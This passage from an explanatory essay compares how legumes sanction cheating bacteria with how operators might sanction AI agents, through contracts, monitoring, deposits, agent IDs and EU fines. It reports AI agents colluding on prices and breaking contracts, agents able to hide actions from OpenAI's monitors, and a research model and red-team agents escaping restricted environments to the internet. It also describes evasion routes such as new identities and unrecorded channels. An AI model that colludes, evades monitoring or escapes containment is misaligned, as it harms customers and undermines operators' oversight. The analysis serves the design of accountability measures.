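For the last column, the researchers calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Without a contract, a mediator or repeated play, selection removed the models that sometimes cooperated. With any of these arrangements, it removed the models that used the arrangement badly, and cooperation became almost universal. This is a hopeful sign that competition may not make agents more selfish when such arrangements exist, but the calculation used fixed payoffs and didn't let models develop new ways of cheating.

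Reputation was the weakest arrangement, and extra information about earlier partners didn't help. But in the Donor Game, a longer history helped Claude agents, perhaps because they inherited strategies that used it.

Contracts did best in *CoopEval*, where one vote settled the contract for the whole game. In Ng and Shen's market, agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, and honest agents earned less with contracts (1,130) than with talk alone. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. Enforcement that is sound in theory can evidently do more harm than good if it slows honest trade.

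All of these arrangements protect the participants, even when those participants are sellers fixing prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude. An operator that enforces contracts between agents would therefore also have to decide which contracts to refuse.

### What a sanction needs

A pea plant measures what its nodules contribute by the nitrogen it receives, but an operator who receives an agent's work usually has to check whether the work is good and how the agent did it. At OpenAI, automated systems inspect the activity of the company's most capable models when they use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this inspection adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

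Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the monitoring prevents. If each catch prevents damage worth 100 times a task's usual computing cost, monitoring is worthwhile when it catches misconduct in more than one task in 500. An operator worried about a serious break-in should therefore monitor even when misconduct is very rare, while one worried about sloppy answers may do better with occasional checks.

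The operator must also identify the agent at fault. Peas cut the carbon supply to a whole mixed nodule, so the good strain in it loses carbon along with the bad one. Suspending a whole team of agents likewise penalises those that followed the rules. Idowu and colleagues point out that an audit may show that prices are too high without showing which agent caused it. Human cartels leave emails and minutes of meetings, but two copies of a model may set the same high price only because they reason alike, without exchanging any messages.

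Governments get around this problem partly by rewarding confessions. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar pardon for the first agent to report collusion. But an agent that has drifted into charging high prices may have nothing to confess, because it never identified its behavior as collusion. If the reward is too generous, agents could also take turns colluding and reporting.

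An operator may be unable to do without an agent even when it knows the agent is cheating. Peas sanction a mediocre strain only when they have a better one. In Bracale Syrnikov's market, suspending one firm left its rival with a monopoly, which is worse for customers than the collusion it was meant to punish. The program suspended firms only 12 times and turned down 244 other requests because the collusion hadn't lasted long enough.

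Idowu and colleagues recommend bringing in new agents regularly and using models from different developers. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. In Bracale Syrnikov's market, however, agents from different developers colluded about as much as copies of one model. Variety may be more useful as a source of replacements, since an operator whose agents are all copies of one model can't withdraw that model without stopping all of its agents.

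Finally, to keep cheaters rare, a sanction has to affect what gets copied. When a legume starves a nodule, the bacteria inside reproduce less. Bracale Syrnikov's fines changed what agents did during a run, but every new run began with the same models.

A banned agent may also return in disguise. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that replaces a banned "Model A" with "Model A.1", which differs by 1%. If a new identity costs e, a cheater will abandon the old one whenever the penalty F is larger than e. With a chance of detection p and a gain g, deterrence therefore requires:

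p × min(F, e) > g

If cheating gains an agent 2 units and the operator catches half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 4 units to deter cheating. But if a new identity costs only 1 unit, even a fine of 1,000 won't deter anyone, because an agent can abandon the fined identity and buy another.

Competition between companies can also undo a sanction. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) separates selection among AI agents within a company from selection among companies. If one company deletes agents that overcharge customers and a rival keeps its own, the rival may earn more and expand. Overcharging could then become more common in the industry even as it disappears from the first company.

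### Tying access to accountability

An operator can make new identities more expensive by requiring a deposit, which the agent's owner loses if the agent cheats. In the example above, a deposit of more than 4 units would be enough. Honest owners get their money back, unless the operator wrongly accuses their agents. But a large deposit also keeps out newcomers, which leaves the operator with fewer replacements. Idowu and colleagues note that high barriers to entry also make collusion easier.

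Unlike a deposit, a metabolic constraint works without anybody having to catch the cheater. A lasR mutant loses the ability to use adenosine well as soon as it loses LasR. The closest equivalent for an AI agent would be a credential that it needs for its own work and that also links its actions to somebody accountable for them. An agent that dropped the credential to avoid blame would immediately lose its access.

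*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts needed to identify AI agents and control their access. Each running copy of an agent would have its own ID. The ID could link to a person or company, without making the name public, and to certificates that state which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it. A website could require an ID from every agent and offer agents a separate channel, faster than the pages built for people.

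Refusing access to agents without an ID deters cheating only if the access an agent loses is worth more than it gains by cheating. Suppose an agent earns 5 units a day through a payment service and could gain 3 by working without an ID. If the service turns away every agent without one, cheating leaves the agent 2 units worse off. But if the agent can still do half its work through services that don't require an ID, it loses only 2.5 units of income and ends up 0.5 units better off. The scheme therefore depends on how many services take part, and each service may have an incentive to accept unidentified agents for the extra business.

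Many of the tools needed to enforce such rules on AI agents already exist for people and websites. Google and other companies let users sign in to many sites with one account, browsers check certificates that show who controls a website, and escrow services hold a payment until both sides have met their obligations. Chan and colleagues note that existing login tokens can't be used to track an agent from one service to another or to link it to the helper agents it creates. Their paper sets out proposals and research questions, not experiments.

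Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a later proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, which combines identities that others can't forge with permanent records of what agents do. The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov's group included a permanent record and a digital fingerprint, but the fingerprint identified the rules in force rather than the agents. Ng and Shen's contracts were closer to a deposit, because the program automatically took 6 units from any agent that broke a contract and gave them to the victim. However, the program didn't hold the money in advance, and access to the market didn't depend on it. Agents still broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

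### How the link can come apart

Pleiotropy fails to protect cooperation when a mutant keeps the private trait and drops only the public one. An agent could do the same by keeping its ID for ordinary work and misbehaving where nothing records its actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness of this kind in OpenAI's internal systems, which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

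An agent might also avoid the ID by using the pages built for people. Chan and colleagues wrote when agents were still bad at using ordinary websites, and they think the chance to establish separate channels may not last, because better agents would need them less. Somebody could also steal an ID or obtain many of them. Chan and colleagues cite a man who used fake accounts to stream music he had made with AI, defrauding Spotify of millions of dollars. Linking each ID to a verified person would make this harder, but it would also threaten the anonymity that whistleblowers and others rely on.

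A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. AI agents certified by a lax issuer could likewise gain access without being held accountable. A service that relied on those certificates might be worse off than one that trusted nobody, because it would have less reason to check agents itself.

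### Pauses and fines in practice

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for pausing agent activity without proof of misconduct. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but a temporary pause does much less harm to an innocent agent than deletion or a permanent ban.

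In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and other work in which they used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws it found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring.

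OpenAI's pause was closer to a quarantine than to a legume's sanction, because it stopped well-behaved agents along with the rest. It did affect training, which passes behaviour on to later copies by adjusting the weights they inherit. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume, and a company that halts its most capable models has a strong reason to resume quickly because it has nothing better to replace them with.

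A government can intervene when a company doesn't want to restrict its own AI model. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power only since August 2026, so it has had little time to use it.

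The cap limits what such a fine can deter. If the Commission detected half of all violations, the largest fine would deter a big company only from violations that gained it less than 1.5% of its annual turnover. Withdrawing a model could cost the provider much more, because it would lose all its European income from that model. Withdrawal would also affect every copy the provider runs in Europe, though it couldn't retrieve weights people had already downloaded.
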